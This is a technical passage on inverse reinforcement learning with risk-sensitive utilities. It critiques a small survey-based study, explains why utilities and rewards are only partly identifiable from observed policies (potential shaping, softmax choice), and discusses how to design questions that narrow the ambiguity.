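Single gambles cannot show whether someone would act differently after earning more in earlier stages. Lazzati and Metelli therefore asked 15 members of their laboratory about a problem with five stages, three actions and four states, which are levels called Low, Medium, High and Top. Everyone starts in Medium with no money. The actions could be called staying, climbing and cashing in. The table gives each action's reward in euros and the chance of moving to another level.

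| Level | Stay | Climb | Cash in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0, with a 1/3 chance of rising to Medium | 0 |
| Medium | 30 | 0, with a 1/3 chance of rising to High | 60, with a 1/5 chance of falling to Low |
| High | 100 | 0, with a 1/3 chance of rising to Top | 200, with a 1/5 chance of falling to Medium |
| Top | 500 | 0 | 1,000, with a 1/5 chance of falling to High |

The participants knew all of this and had enough background to understand it. The hard part for them was deciding how long to go without income to reach a better level.

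Lazzati and Metelli asked people what they would do at 33 combinations of level, stage and accumulated reward. Nine questions were about Medium at stage 4, with between 0 and 400 euros already earned, and eight were about High at stage 4, with up to 1,000 euros. They did not ask about Low, where only climbing can lead to any money, or about the last stage, where cashing in always pays at least as much as the alternatives.

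For amounts that were not on the list, they used the participant's answer for the nearest listed amount at the same level and stage. The gap between the actual and listed amounts can be largest at Top in stage 4, where the list had only 0 and 60 euros. A participant who climbs twice in a row and then cashes in at Top can still be there in stage 4 with 1,000 euros, and is then assumed to act as they said they would with 60.

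Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on the accumulated reward. Lazzati and Metelli take this as support for their model over earlier ones that assume Markovian policies.

The result is weaker than it looks, because a policy stops being Markovian as soon as one answer differs from the others at the same level and stage. Thirty of the 33 questions belong to groups that vary only the amount earned. A participant who means to ignore that amount but slips at random on one answer in 30 has about a 64% chance of slipping at least once in those 30 answers, so 15 such people would produce, on average, nine or ten policies that seem to depend on earnings. Repeating some questions would have shown how often people slip, but the list contains no repeats. Someone who sees the same situation nine times with a different amount each time may also conclude that the amount is supposed to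 matter.

### What one answer establishes

The questions about Medium at stage 4 are the easiest to analyse, because only one more choice follows and everyone is assumed to cash in then. For a person who has already earned y euros, the three actions amount to these lotteries.

| Action at stage 4 | Added to y by the end | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 90 for certain | 90 |
| Cash in | 120 with chance 0.8, 60 with chance 0.2 | 108 |
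| Climb | 200 with chance 1/3, 60 with chance 2/3 | 106.7 |

Suppose the person says they would cash in. Under expected utility this must be at least as good as climbing, so

0.8U(y+120) + 0.2U(y+60) ≥ ⅓U(y+200) + ⅔U(y+60).

Subtracting U(y+60) from both sides and rearranging gives

[U(y+120) − U(y+60)] / [U(y+200) − U(y+60)] ≥ 5/12,

or about 0.417. The ratio is the share of the utility gained between y+60 and y+200 euros that the person already has at y+120. Three standard curves give the following values.

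| Utility | Ratio at y = 0 | Ratio at y = 400 | Better of the two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.429 | 0.429 | cash in, both times |
| Square root | 0.502 | 0.445 | cash in, both times |
| Square | 0.297 | 0.396 | climb, both times |

The answer "cash in" at y = 0 therefore rules out the square utility but not the other two. The comparison with climbing also leaves every other concave curve and some convex ones, because the inequality fails only if a euro between 120 and 200 is worth, on average, over 5% more than a euro between 60 and 120.

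Cashing in must also be at least as good as staying, which requires that a euro between 60 and 90 be worth, on average, at most four times as much as a euro between 90 and 120. Few people have utility functions with a ratio that high, so the comparison with staying rules out little.

The answer "stay" would be far more informative, because it requires that sharp bend. Among exponential utilities 1 − e^(−cx), only those with c of at least 0.046 per euro bend that sharply. A person with such a utility would prefer 15 euros for sure to a 50% chance of any prize, however large.

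Suppose the same person would cash in with 0 euros but climb with 400, the most anyone can have at Medium in stage 4. The second answer reverses the inequality at y = 400, so a euro between 520 and 600 must be worth at least 5% more on average than a euro between 460 and 520. No concave utility allows this. Linear and exponential utilities are also excluded, as they are by any switch (ties aside). The person seems to take more risk as they get richer, like the person in the original wallet problem, but the reason must be different. Climbing has a slightly lower average than cashing in and a much wider spread, so only someone who is risk-seeking over part of that range would choose it.

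A switch from staying with nothing to cashing in with 400 would be closer to the wallet problem. It requires a utility curve that bends sharply just above 60 euros and less sharply above 460, which a concave curve can do. So an observer learns much less from how many people change their answers than from which actions they switch between.

### Testing candidate curves against the answers

In an additional experiment, Lazzati and Metelli tested which utility function best represents the participants' policies. They compared the three standard curves with a fourth that they built separately for each participant from eight standard-gamble questions. The questions compared sure amounts between 10 and 2,000 euros with a chance of winning 5,000 euros, and the researchers joined the resulting points with straight lines.

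They scored each curve by its non-compatibility, which is how much less expected utility the participant's policy has under that curve than the best policy does. To compare curves, they expressed this difference as a percentage of the best policy's expected utility. The table shows the averages and the scores for four of the participants.

| Utility | Average of 15 | Participant 2 | Participant 4 | Participant 10 | Participant 11 |
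|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28% | 58% | 1% | 56% | 1% |
| Square root | 13% | 28% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Square | 45% | 86% | 1% | 88% | 1% |
| Own standard-gamble curve | 22% | 76% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

Lazzati and Metelli conclude that the square-root utility does better than the linear utility that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes. They also write that it outperforms every participant's own standard-gamble curve, but their figures show this for only 12 of the 15 participants. The two tie for participant 11, and the standard-gamble curve does better for participants 4 and 10. They suggest that people can't apply the utility they use for a single decision to a problem with several decisions, and that the square root probably overfits this simple problem.

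A more basic difficulty with comparing the linear and square-root curves is that they have the same best policy, as working backwards through the chances and payoffs shows. Under both, the person should climb at every level below Top through stage 4, except at Medium in stage 4, where they should cash in. They should also cash in at Top in any stage, and at every level in the last stage. The square-root curve's better score therefore can't come from predicting more of the answers.

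The scores differ because the same departure from that policy loses a larger share of the achievable expected utility under the linear curve than under the square root. Someone who stays in Medium for four stages and then cashes in gets a guaranteed 180 euros. The best policy averages about 797 euros, so under the linear utility this person falls 77% short. Under the square root, their expected utility is 13.4, against 23.8 for the best policy, a shortfall of 44%. This caution is a smaller mistake for a person with square-root utility, but a person who really had that utility would still have climbed.

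The square utility has the same best policy, except that the person also climbs at Medium in stage 4. Under all three curves, the best action doesn't depend on what the person has earned so far, so none of the curves can fully explain the ten participants whose answers varied with their earnings, even though that variation is the main evidence for the model.

The standard-gamble scores are also hard to interpret. If a curve rises almost to its maximum within the first hundred euros, nearly any policy that avoids ending with nothing will score close to the best. Participant 10's 2% could mean that the curve predicts their choices well, or that it is too flat for the policy to matter much. The questions also required fine distinctions between very small probabilities, which people tend to be especially poor at weighing. For example, a risk-neutral person would trade a sure 30 euros for a 0.6%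 chance of 5,000.

### Choosing the next question

The nine questions about Medium at stage 4 could not have separated the linear from the square-root utility, however carefully people answered, but they could have if climbing from Medium succeeded with probability 0.37 instead of ⅓. The ratio would then have to reach 0.4625 for cashing in to be better. A person with linear utility would now climb, because climbing averages 111.80 euros and cashing in averages 108. A person with square-root utility would cash in if they had nothing, with an expected utility of 10.31 against 10.11 for climbing, but would climb if they had 400 euros, with 22.58 against 22.53 for cashing in. The square-root utility would therefore predict a switch, which it never did in the original problem.

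Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, automate the search for such questions. They start from a finite list of candidate risk attitudes, each a risk measure that combines the average loss with the average of the worst losses, together with a cost for each state. The same procedure could be applied to utilities over returns.

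After each answer, the algorithm computes the regret for each candidate, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of the best one if that candidate is the true one. This is the same idea as non-compatibility. The candidate's weight is then

weight ∝ exp(−k × total regret so far),

where k sets how quickly the weights respond. A candidate loses weight quickly if the person's answers would have been expensive mistakes under it.

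For each possible question, the algorithm then takes the best choice under each of the two leading candidate utility functions and calculates that choice's regret under the other. It multiplies the two regrets and picks the question with the largest product. Both regrets have to be large, so each function must give its own best choice a much higher value than the other function's best choice. Another version averages the product over all pairs of candidates, according to their current weights.

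Cheng and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, every pair of different candidates has a question that separates them, so even random questions will eventually single out the true candidate if it is on the list. One condition is that there are at least three different outcomes. With only two, everyone picks the option with the smaller chance of the worse outcome, whatever their attitude to risk.

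In simulations with 36 candidates and 500 possible questions, random questioning needed up to 5,000 rounds to converge, while both designed versions converged much faster. Cheng and colleagues intend the method for automated investment advice, and they point out that a client will not answer hundreds of questions. Raising k gives a confident result sooner, but if k is too high the algorithm may settle on the wrong candidate.

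They also tested what happens when the true attitude is missing from the list. Random questioning did not single out any candidate, while the designed versions settled, after some delay, on the closest one. That may be good enough for predicting similar choices. But the final weight looks just as certain as when the candidate is correct, so it shows only that the candidate fit the answers better than the others on the list.

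These tests questioned only simulated people. In the multi-stage version, the simulated person gives a complete policy each round and evaluates it with a recursive risk measure, for which a Markovian policy is enough. The current method therefore doesn't test for the kind of dependence on earnings that the survey was meant to find. Question designers also have to decide what they want to learn. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) choose questions for their effect on later behaviour and skip those that would only refine parameters that don't affect it.

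### How far to trust stated answers

The survey asked about situations that an observer would seldom see. A person who follows the best policy for a linear or square-root utility is at Medium in stage 4 about 30% of the time, always with 0 euros. An observer would learn only one of the nine answers for that situation, and could never see whether having 400 euros would have changed the person's choice. Even someone who climbs once and then cashes in twice has only a 5% chance of arriving there with 400 euros.

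Prospect theory and conditional value-at-risk can also make choices depend on earnings, so the answers to such questions still leave several explanations open. The count of ten people does not distinguish these models from a curved utility over returns.

It also gives only a rough idea of how common the behaviour is. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, ten of them behaving this way would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 38% to 88%. But they were colleagues in a laboratory that studies decision problems, and people with that training may compute averages where others would decide intuitively.

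People may also not act as they say they would. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people a list of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with the chance of the better prize rising from one line to the next. The line at which a person switches to the riskier lottery measures their risk aversion. Multiplying real payoffs by 20 or more made people much more cautious, while multiplying hypothetical payoffs by the same factors made little difference.

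Other economists objected that the order of the tasks could have affected the result. Holt and Laury ran new sessions without that problem and again found that higher stakes increased risk aversion when the money was real. The survey's participants considered imaginary sums of up to several thousand euros, so they may have overstated how much risk they would take. Holt and Laury's experiment used single choices, so it does not show whether real money would make people's answers depend more or less on what they had already earned.

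Paying people according to their answers would reward misreporting in the trade-off method, because overstating the first answer leads to better lotteries in later questions. A survey of whole policies avoids this problem because the experimenter can collect all the answers, run the problem once under the stated policy, and pay out the result. At one-hundredth of the stakes, the average payment per person would be at most about eight euros under any policy in the survey problem. However, smaller stakes would test a different part of the utility curve, and most people's curves are probably close to straight over a few euros.

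## What a policy reveals when rewards are known

Lazzati and Metelli show that many utility functions can be consistent with a person's choices even when the observer knows the rewards and the probability of each outcome, the person always takes the best action, and the observer has watched enough episodes to know what the person does in every situation that comes up. Unlike an interviewer, the observer cannot ask about situations that the person would never meet.

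The utility functions that remain form the feasible set. For an observed policy π, it contains every U for which

J(π, U) = the highest value of J(π′, U) over all policies π′,

where J(π, U) is the expected utility of the return under π. The candidates are the continuous, strictly increasing functions with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. The condition amounts to a list of comparisons, one for each policy π′ that the person could have followed instead:

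Σ [P(G under π) − P(G under π′)] × U(G) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the possible returns G. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the values of U, so the average of any two feasible utilities is also feasible. The inequalities involve U only at returns that can occur in this problem, and between those returns the curve can take any increasing shape.

### Only the situations reached count

Lazzati and Metelli prove (Proposition D.1) that a utility is feasible exactly when it makes the observed action optimal in every combination of state, stage and accumulated reward that the policy reaches with positive probability. The policy's actions in other combinations do not affect which utilities are feasible.

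To see why, write the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one as a sum over situations:

shortfall = Σ (chance of reaching the situation) × (utility lost by the action taken there).

None of the terms is negative, so the shortfall is zero only if the person loses nothing in any situation they have a chance of reaching. A situation they never reach has probability zero, so it adds nothing to the shortfall.

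In the job-and-venture problem, a person with square-root utility takes the venture, so they reach the later offer with 0 or 300 euros and never with the 100 that the job pays. Consider a second person whose utility is 12.9 instead of 12.25 for 150 euros, 15.5 instead of 15.81 for 250 euros, and the same for all other amounts. They also take the venture, which has an expected utility of 13.17 against 12.9 for the job, and they also take the 50 euros when they have 0 and gamble when they have 300. The two would differ only if they had 100 euros, when the second person would take the 50 and the first would gamble. Since neither ever reaches the offer with 100 euros, observing their choices in this problem cannot distinguish them, but asking what they would do in that case can.

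The answer to that question is informative only if the observer assumes that the person would also choose well in situations that their own earlier choices rule out, where they have had no practice. An optimal policy can prescribe a foolish action in a situation it never reaches, because its expected utility doesn't depend on what it prescribes there.

The survey of laboratory members asked about 33 situations, but someone who follows the best policy for a linear or square-root utility reaches only 10 of them. Lazzati and Metelli estimated the returns of each participant's policy from 10,000 simulated runs, so answers about situations that those runs never reached did not affect the non-compatibility scores. Those answers could still make a policy non-Markovian.

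Adjusting a series of gambles until a person is indifferent gives equalities between expected utilities, whereas observing their behaviour gives inequalities. If an interviewer asks ten times whether the person prefers a sure 250 euros or a chance of winning 1,000, each time setting the chance to the midpoint of the range still possible for U(250), the answers narrow that range to about a thousandth of the utility scale. An ordinary decision problem has fixed odds, which would make the person indifferent only by luck. Even then, the observer could not tell, because an indifferent person still chooses one option.

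### One action and the curves that fit it

Example 4.1 of Lazzati and Metelli has two stages, and the person makes one choice that matters. A bold action gives an immediate reward of 1, and a steady action gives 0.5. Chance then determines the second reward. The table gives the probability of each total reward.

| Action | Return 1 | Return 1.5 | Return 2 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.35 |
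| Steady | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.40 |

The person takes the bold action. Write a for U(1) and b for U(1.5), and recall that U(2) = 2. The bold action is optimal exactly when

0.4a + 0.5b + 0.1 × 2 ≥ 0.2a + 0.8b,

which simplifies to 3b ≤ 2 + 2a. Another way to write this is 2 − b ≥ 2(b − a). The step from 1.5 to 2 must add at least twice as much utility as the step from 1 to 1.5.

The observation rules out a linear utility, which gives the two steps equal weight. It also rules out every concave utility, because under those the later step adds no more than the earlier one. It even rules out some risk-seeking utilities. Under G²/2, the later step adds only 1.4 times as much as the earlier one, and under G³/4 it adds 1.95 times as much, which is just too little. G⁴/8 is consistent with the observation, because under it the later step adds about 2.7 times as much.

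From a single action, the observer can therefore rule out everyone who is risk-neutral or risk-averse throughout. But the remaining utilities need not be convex. For example, one with U(1) = 1 and U(1.5) = 1.1 can rise in a straight line up to 1, then flatten, then climb steeply. A person with this utility is cautious about some gambles and eager for others. The observer learns nothing about the utility's shape below 1, because no return below 1 is possible in this problem.

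All pairs (a, b) with 0 < a < b < 2 form a triangle when plotted, and exactly a third of its area satisfies the inequality. The observer learns how a and b are related but can't narrow the range of either value alone, because any a between 0 and 2 is still possible with a suitable b, and any b in that range with a suitable a.

### Feasible utilities that disagree

The ambiguity matters because different feasible utilities can lead to different conclusions. Lazzati and Metelli show this in four propositions for an observer who wants to predict, imitate or evaluate behavior.

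Proposition 4.1 concerns prediction when the transition probabilities change. The proof uses two utility functions that differ at only one possible return and both make the observed action optimal. In the new problem, the rejected action has different odds, and it beats the observed action under one utility function but not the other. Two people with these utility functions would therefore make the same choice in the original problem but different choices in the new one.

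Proposition 4.2 does the same for a change of rewards. The person chooses between actions A and B, and the new rewards change the returns but not their probabilities.

| Action | Returns under the old rewards | Returns under the new rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 1, at even odds | 0.5 or 1.5, at even odds |
| B | 0.5 with chance 0.9, 1.5 with chance 0.1 | 1 with chance 0.9, 0 with chance 0.1 |

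Under the old rewards the person takes A, which requires 5U(1) ≥ 9U(0.5) + U(1.5). Lazzati and Metelli pick two utility functions that satisfy this, both with U(0.5) = 0.1 and U(1.5) = 1.5. The first has U(1) = 0.9 and the second has U(1) = 0.8. Under the new rewards, A is worth 0.80 under both functions, while B is worth 0.81 under the first and 0.72 under the second. The best action is therefore B for the first function and A for the second, as the proposition requires.

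In this example, someone who took the other person's best action would lose only 0.01 or 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 2. The losses can be much larger with other utilities that fit the same behaviour. If U(0.5) = 0.01 and U(1.5) = 1.99, then U(1) can be 0.42 or 1.98, and the two people would lose 0.62 and 0.78 by taking each other's best action.

Predictions would be unreliable if the new problem offered returns that could not occur in the old one, because only monotonicity would constrain the utility of those returns. Lazzati and Metelli therefore prove both propositions in two versions. In the more informative version, the possible returns are the same before and after the change, so the failure is not due to unfamiliar amounts.

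Proposition 4.3 concerns imitation, where the problem does not change. The person can choose a sure return of 0.5, a 9% chance of 1, or nothing, and takes the sure 0.5. The following two utilities both fit this choice.

| Utility | U(0.5) | U(1) | Value of the sure 0.5 | Value of the 9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| U₂ | 1.099 | 1.1 | 1.099 | 0.099 |

Under U₁, the 9% chance is exactly as good as the sure return, so an imitator that settled on U₁ and maximised it might take the gamble. A person with utility U₂ would then lose 1, half of the scale. For any ε up to 0.1, mixing in some probability of the worthless option gives a policy that falls short by ε under U₁ and by at least 1 under U₂. The loss of 1 depends on the utilities that Lazzati and Metelli chose and isn't an upper limit. With U(0.5) = 1.98 and U(1) = 1.99, the loss would be 1.80.

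Lazzati and Metelli note that an imitator can avoid this by copying the person's action without inferring a utility. But the imitator then has no basis for choosing an action in situations where it has never seen the person act.

**Proposition 4.4** concerns evaluation and has the simplest proof. A person chooses among guaranteed returns of 0, 1 and 2, and takes 2. Every increasing utility function fits this choice, including one with U(1) = 0.1 and one with U(1) = 1.1, which differ by 1 in the value they give to the action that returns 1. Because the returns are guaranteed, the choice cannot reveal anything about the shape of the utility function.

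### How bad the ambiguity is

All four are existence proofs. Each shows that two feasible utilities disagree in some problem with some observed policy. Lazzati and Metelli constructed the problems for this purpose, so the proofs don't show how often such disagreements occur or how large they are in problems people actually face.

The severity also depends on what else the observer assumes. Suppose they know that the person is not risk-seeking, so U is concave. In the imitation example, concavity means that U(1) is at most twice U(0.5), so the 9% chance is worth at most 18% of the sure return. A nearly optimal policy must then nearly always take the sure return. A policy that falls short by ε under one concave utility falls short by less than 5ε under any other, and the proof of Proposition 4.3 no longer works in this problem. The evaluation example still holds, because concave utilities allow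 any U(1) from 1 to just under 2.

In the survey, the linear, square-root and square utilities all come within about 1% of explaining the policies of participants 4, 9 and 11. Lazzati and Metelli point to participants 4 and 11 as an empirical sign that one problem doesn't determine the utility. An observer could hardly tell whether these people avoid risk, ignore it or seek it. But this is one small problem, in which the three utilities have nearly the same best policy, so it too doesn't show what is typical.

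In a particular problem, the observer does not need to guess. The constraints on U are linear, and so is the expected utility of any given policy, so linear programming can find the lowest and highest value that the feasible utilities give it. It can do the same for the difference between two policies, which is sometimes much better determined than either value. In Example 4.1, switching from the bold action to the steady one would cost the person

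0.1(2 − b) − 0.2(b − a).

This difference is never negative for a feasible utility and is always below 0.2, so an observer who knows almost nothing about a or b still knows that the steady action is worse by less than a tenth of the scale.

### Observing the person in every possible problem

In Proposition 4.5, the observer has far more data. For a fixed problem size with at least three states, two actions and two stages, the observer sees every deterministic optimal policy for every possible choice of transition probabilities and rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that only one utility is consistent with all these policies.

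The proof uses a standard gamble whose outcomes are returns for the whole episode. At the first stage, one action leads to a sure return, and the other leads to a higher return with probability q and a lower one otherwise. As q increases, the optimal action switches from the sure return to the gamble, and both are optimal at exactly one value of q. Because the observer sees all the optimal policies, they can identify that value and set the utility of the sure return equal to the expected utility of the gamble.

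The model doesn't allow a first-stage gamble between returns of H and 0, which would determine each value of U through a single equality, U(G) = qH. Both outcomes follow the same first action and so share its reward, which is at most 1. A return of H requires that reward to be 1, so the other return is at least 1. The proof links three gambles instead.

| Sure return | Gamble | Equality at indifference |
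|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | H with probability q₁, otherwise 1 | U(1.5) = q₁H + (1 − q₁)U(1) |
| 1 | 1.5 with probability q₂, otherwise 0.5 | U(1) = q₂U(1.5) + (1 − q₂)U(0.5) |
| 0.5 | 1 with probability q₃, otherwise 0 | U(0.5) = q₃U(1) |

These are three equations in three unknowns, and solving them gives

U(1) = q₁q₂H / [q₁q₂ + (1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)].

Once the observer knows U(1), one more gamble determines the utility of any other return. The gamble is between H and 1 for a return above 1, and between 1 and 0 for a return below 1.

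With two stages, a person with square-root utility has U(G) = √(2G). They are indifferent at about q₁ = 0.54, q₂ = 0.57 and q₃ = 0.71, and the formula returns the correct U(1) of 1.41. If the observer recorded all three probabilities 0.05 too high, the formula would give 1.59, and if 0.05 too low, 1.21. Since every other value is calculated using U(1), the error would affect the whole curve.

Nobody could collect the data the proposition assumes. The proof uses every value of q between 0 and 1 for each gamble, and a separate gamble for each of infinitely many returns. The person must also reveal whenever they are indifferent, make no mistakes, and keep the same utility function throughout.

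The observer doesn't need to see ties, because the person switches from the sure return to the gamble as q passes the point of indifference, and binary search can approximate that point. The observer also doesn't need to measure U at every return, because U is increasing, so its values at two returns bound its values between them. Approximate knowledge of U is enough for most purposes. Lazzati and Metelli show in an appendix that if two utilities differ by at most δ at every possible return, they differ by at most δ in the value of every policy. The best policy under one utility is therefore at most 2δ worse than the best policy under the other, when both are judged by that other utility.

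To know U everywhere to within about a twentieth of the scale, an observer would need at least nine well-spaced points on the curve. At six choices per point, the person would have to make at least 54 choices without a mistake. The session would be long but feasible.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, work out when such finite experiments succeed. An experimenter offers a person one pair of options after another and sees only which option they pick, so the experimenter can't tell when the person is indifferent. They prove that any preferences that fit the choices approach the true ones as the number of suitable pairs grows. The main condition is that whenever one option is at least as good as another, there are options close to the two for which the preference is strict. They apply the result to expected utility, among other cases. They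 also allow for mistakes, as long as the person picks the better option more than half the time. The experimenter then chooses the preferences that disagree least with the recorded choices.

In a later paper, *Recovering utility* (2023), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert warn that a proof of identification, such as Proposition 4.5, does not guarantee that a finite experiment can recover a utility function. They find that recovery becomes possible when outcomes are in money and more money is better, and Lazzati and Metelli assume the same about returns. So there is reason to expect that we could approximate a person's utility from their choices in enough well-chosen problems, but Proposition 4.5 alone does not establish this.

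### Which problems to add

When an observer has watched the same person in several problems, the feasible set is the intersection of the sets from each problem. A new problem helps only if it rules out utility functions that the earlier ones allowed. A problem without chance events never does this, and neither does one that repeats an earlier comparison in a different form.

Such repeats can be hard to recognise. Dividing the inequality from Example 4.1 by three gives

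b ≤ ⅓ × 2 + ⅔a.

An observer would learn exactly the same thing from someone who preferred a gamble with a one-third chance of 2 and a two-thirds chance of 1 to a sure 1.5. This is the gamble in the top row of the table above, with H = 2 and q₁ = 1/3.

Setting q₁ to one sixth in the next problem would halve the remaining area of the triangle, whichever way the person chose. Nine such halvings would leave less than a thousandth of the original triangle. But a could still be anything between 0 and 2, because all these problems compare the same three returns. The observer would know the relation between a and b almost exactly but would need the other two gambles to find their values. A good finite set of problems therefore needs different kinds of comparison that together connect the returns to the fixed values at 0 and H. It also needs enough choices of each kind to narrow the ranges.

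The observer can also choose each new problem based on what the person has done so far, as Cheng and colleagues do in their interactive questioning. They leave open whether one environment can separate a whole group of candidates from all the others. For utilities over returns, a single gamble does this, since it separates people whose indifference point is below q from those whose point is above it. However, the observer can't choose the groups freely. Cheng and colleagues also limit each question to two options, partly because people may choose badly from a long list. With more options, each choice would imply more inequalities, but those inequalities would be less reliable.

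Outside a laboratory, the observer usually has to choose among available problems. Amin and Singh (2016) study the choice of experiments for unknown rewards in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the observer can set any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to learn as much as is theoretically possible. If the observer must choose from a fixed list of environments, a greedy rule that always takes the most informative one next is within logarithmic factors of optimal. Part of the reasoning carries over to utilities. For a given person, each problem rules out the same utilities regardless of order, so the more of those utilities other problems have already excluded, the less it adds. Lazzati and Metelli leave further methods for reducing the ambiguity to future work.

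An observer can also change the problem so that the person reaches a situation that was off-path. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the observer can choose a series of environments, so that the expert visits the same state under different dynamics, but can't question the expert about particular states. An experimenter who wants to know what someone would do at Medium in stage 4 with 400 euros could start them there, give them 400 euros, and observe a real choice instead of asking a hypothetical question. The choice would be evidence about the original problem only if the person treats the gift like money they have earned. Someone who judges every offer as a change from the money they currently have meets this condition, because they ignore both the gift and past earnings.

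## What a policy reveals when rewards are unknown

Even with the linear utility that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes, a reward that is the same for every action in every state fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a solver that only has to find some reward that fits the demonstrations may return this one.

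An observer can exclude constant rewards, as Hansen and colleagues excluded constant utilities. But many rewards that vary between states and actions also fit the person's choices, and some of them give a plausible but wrong account of what the person wants.

### Shaped rewards

Suppose the problem has no final stage, and a reward that arrives t stages from now counts β^t times as much as one that arrives immediately. The discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r with

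r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this change, potential shaping, never alters which policies are optimal.

The proof is short. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards, and let V(s) be the highest Q in that state. Then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s′)]. Now try Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − h(s) as the action values for the shaped reward, which makes V′(s) = V(s) − h(s). This works, because

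r′(s,a) + β E[V′(s′)] = r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s) + β E[V(s′)] − β E[h(s′)] = Q(s,a) − h(s).

The equation for the action values has only one solution, so this must be the solution. The value of every action in state s has decreased by the same amount, h(s), so the ranking of the actions is unchanged.

Take β = 0.9 and a person in state A who can go or stay. Going pays 1 and leads to state B, where they remain for ever and earn 0. Staying pays 0 and leaves them in A. With h(A) = 0 and h(B) = −10, the shaped rewards are

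- going: 1 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −8
- staying: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0
- each stage in B: 0 + 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

Under the shaped reward, the person gets −8 for going and then 1 at every later stage. Those later rewards are worth 9 at the time of going, so the whole plan is worth 1, as it is under the original reward. Going at once is the best plan under both rewards, even though the original reward describes someone who enjoys the journey and doesn't care about the destination, and the shaped one describes someone who hates the journey but likes the destination.

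Suppose the road changes so that going leads back to A. Someone who enjoys the journey should go at every stage, for a total value of 10. Someone who hates it should stay. An adviser who had inferred the shaped reward would tell the first person to stay, and if they followed this advice, they would lose the entire 10.

If the observer sees only that the person goes, shaping is only part of the ambiguity. Even after fixing the rewards for staying and for B at 0, any positive reward for going fits that choice.

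### What choice frequencies add

Softmax choice gives the observer more to work with, because how often a person takes each action depends on how much better one is than another. The probability of action a is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ), where σ is the noise scale, so

σ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

With σ = 0.1, the person in the example goes 64.8% of the time and stays 35.2% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.61, so going is worth 0.1 × 0.61 = 0.061 more than staying. The gap is small because a person who stays can still go at the next stage.

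The observer has now measured a difference in action values, but an action value mixes the immediate reward with everything that follows. Under softmax choice, V(s) becomes σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), the value of being in a state before the person knows which action the shocks will favour. It follows that σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and therefore

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s′)].

The observer knows the first term on the right but not V. For any choice of V, exactly one reward fits the frequencies. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) state the same result in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* for problems with a deadline and rewards that change over time. Two rewards that fit the same frequencies can differ only through their V, so they differ by potential shaping. Conversely, shaping leaves the frequencies unchanged because it subtracts the same h(s)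 from every action value in a state. Softmax choice therefore reveals the reward only up to shaping.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for economists' models in 2002. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) characterised the same set of rewards in machine-learning terms. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents both versions and shows that they use the same model. When their scales match, the economists' unobserved shocks and the machine-learning researchers' bonus for varying one's actions imply the same choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Rawat and Rust prefer the explanation based on shocks because they see no clear reason why people would value randomness for its own sake.

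The table shows four rewards that all imply the observed 64.8%, and what each predicts if the road changes so that going leads back to A.

| Assumption | Going | Staying | Each stage in B | Predicted share going after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying and B pay 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | over 99.9% |
| Staying pays 0 and B pays 1 | −8 | 0 | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Rewards depend only on the state, and A pays 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 50% |
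| V is 0 everywhere | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0 | 64.8% |

The last row is the reward r = σ log π, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. It assigns higher rewards to the actions the person already chooses more often. V stays at 0 however the transitions change, so the predicted choice frequencies in each state stay the same.

These calculations treat σ as known. If it isn't, the observer learns the rewards only as multiples of σ, because doubling σ and every reward leaves the choice frequencies unchanged. The calculations also assume that the softmax formula is right. If the person's choices varied in some other way, log ratios would not measure differences in value.

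### Fixing part of the reward by assumption

Magnac and Thesmar's solution is to assume that the reward of one reference action in each state is known. The observer can then find V from how often the person takes that action. In the example, suppose that staying pays 0. Its action value is then 0.9V(A), and by the softmax formula it is also V(A) + σ log π(stay|A). Equating the two gives

0.1 V(A) = −0.1 × log 0.352,

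so V(A) is about 1.04. In B there is only one action, and if it pays 0, then V(B) = 0. The reward for going is therefore

r(go) = 0.1 × log 0.648 + 1.04 − 0.9 × 0 = 1.00.

The same steps work with any number of states. The reference action gives one equation per state, and together these equations have a unique solution for V.

In Rust's study of bus engines, the reference action is replacing the engine, whose cost the model specifies in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time. Their reference action is to stop reading, which gives no reward and leads to a state with no further rewards. This let the researchers separate how much readers enjoyed an episode from how much they looked forward to the next one.

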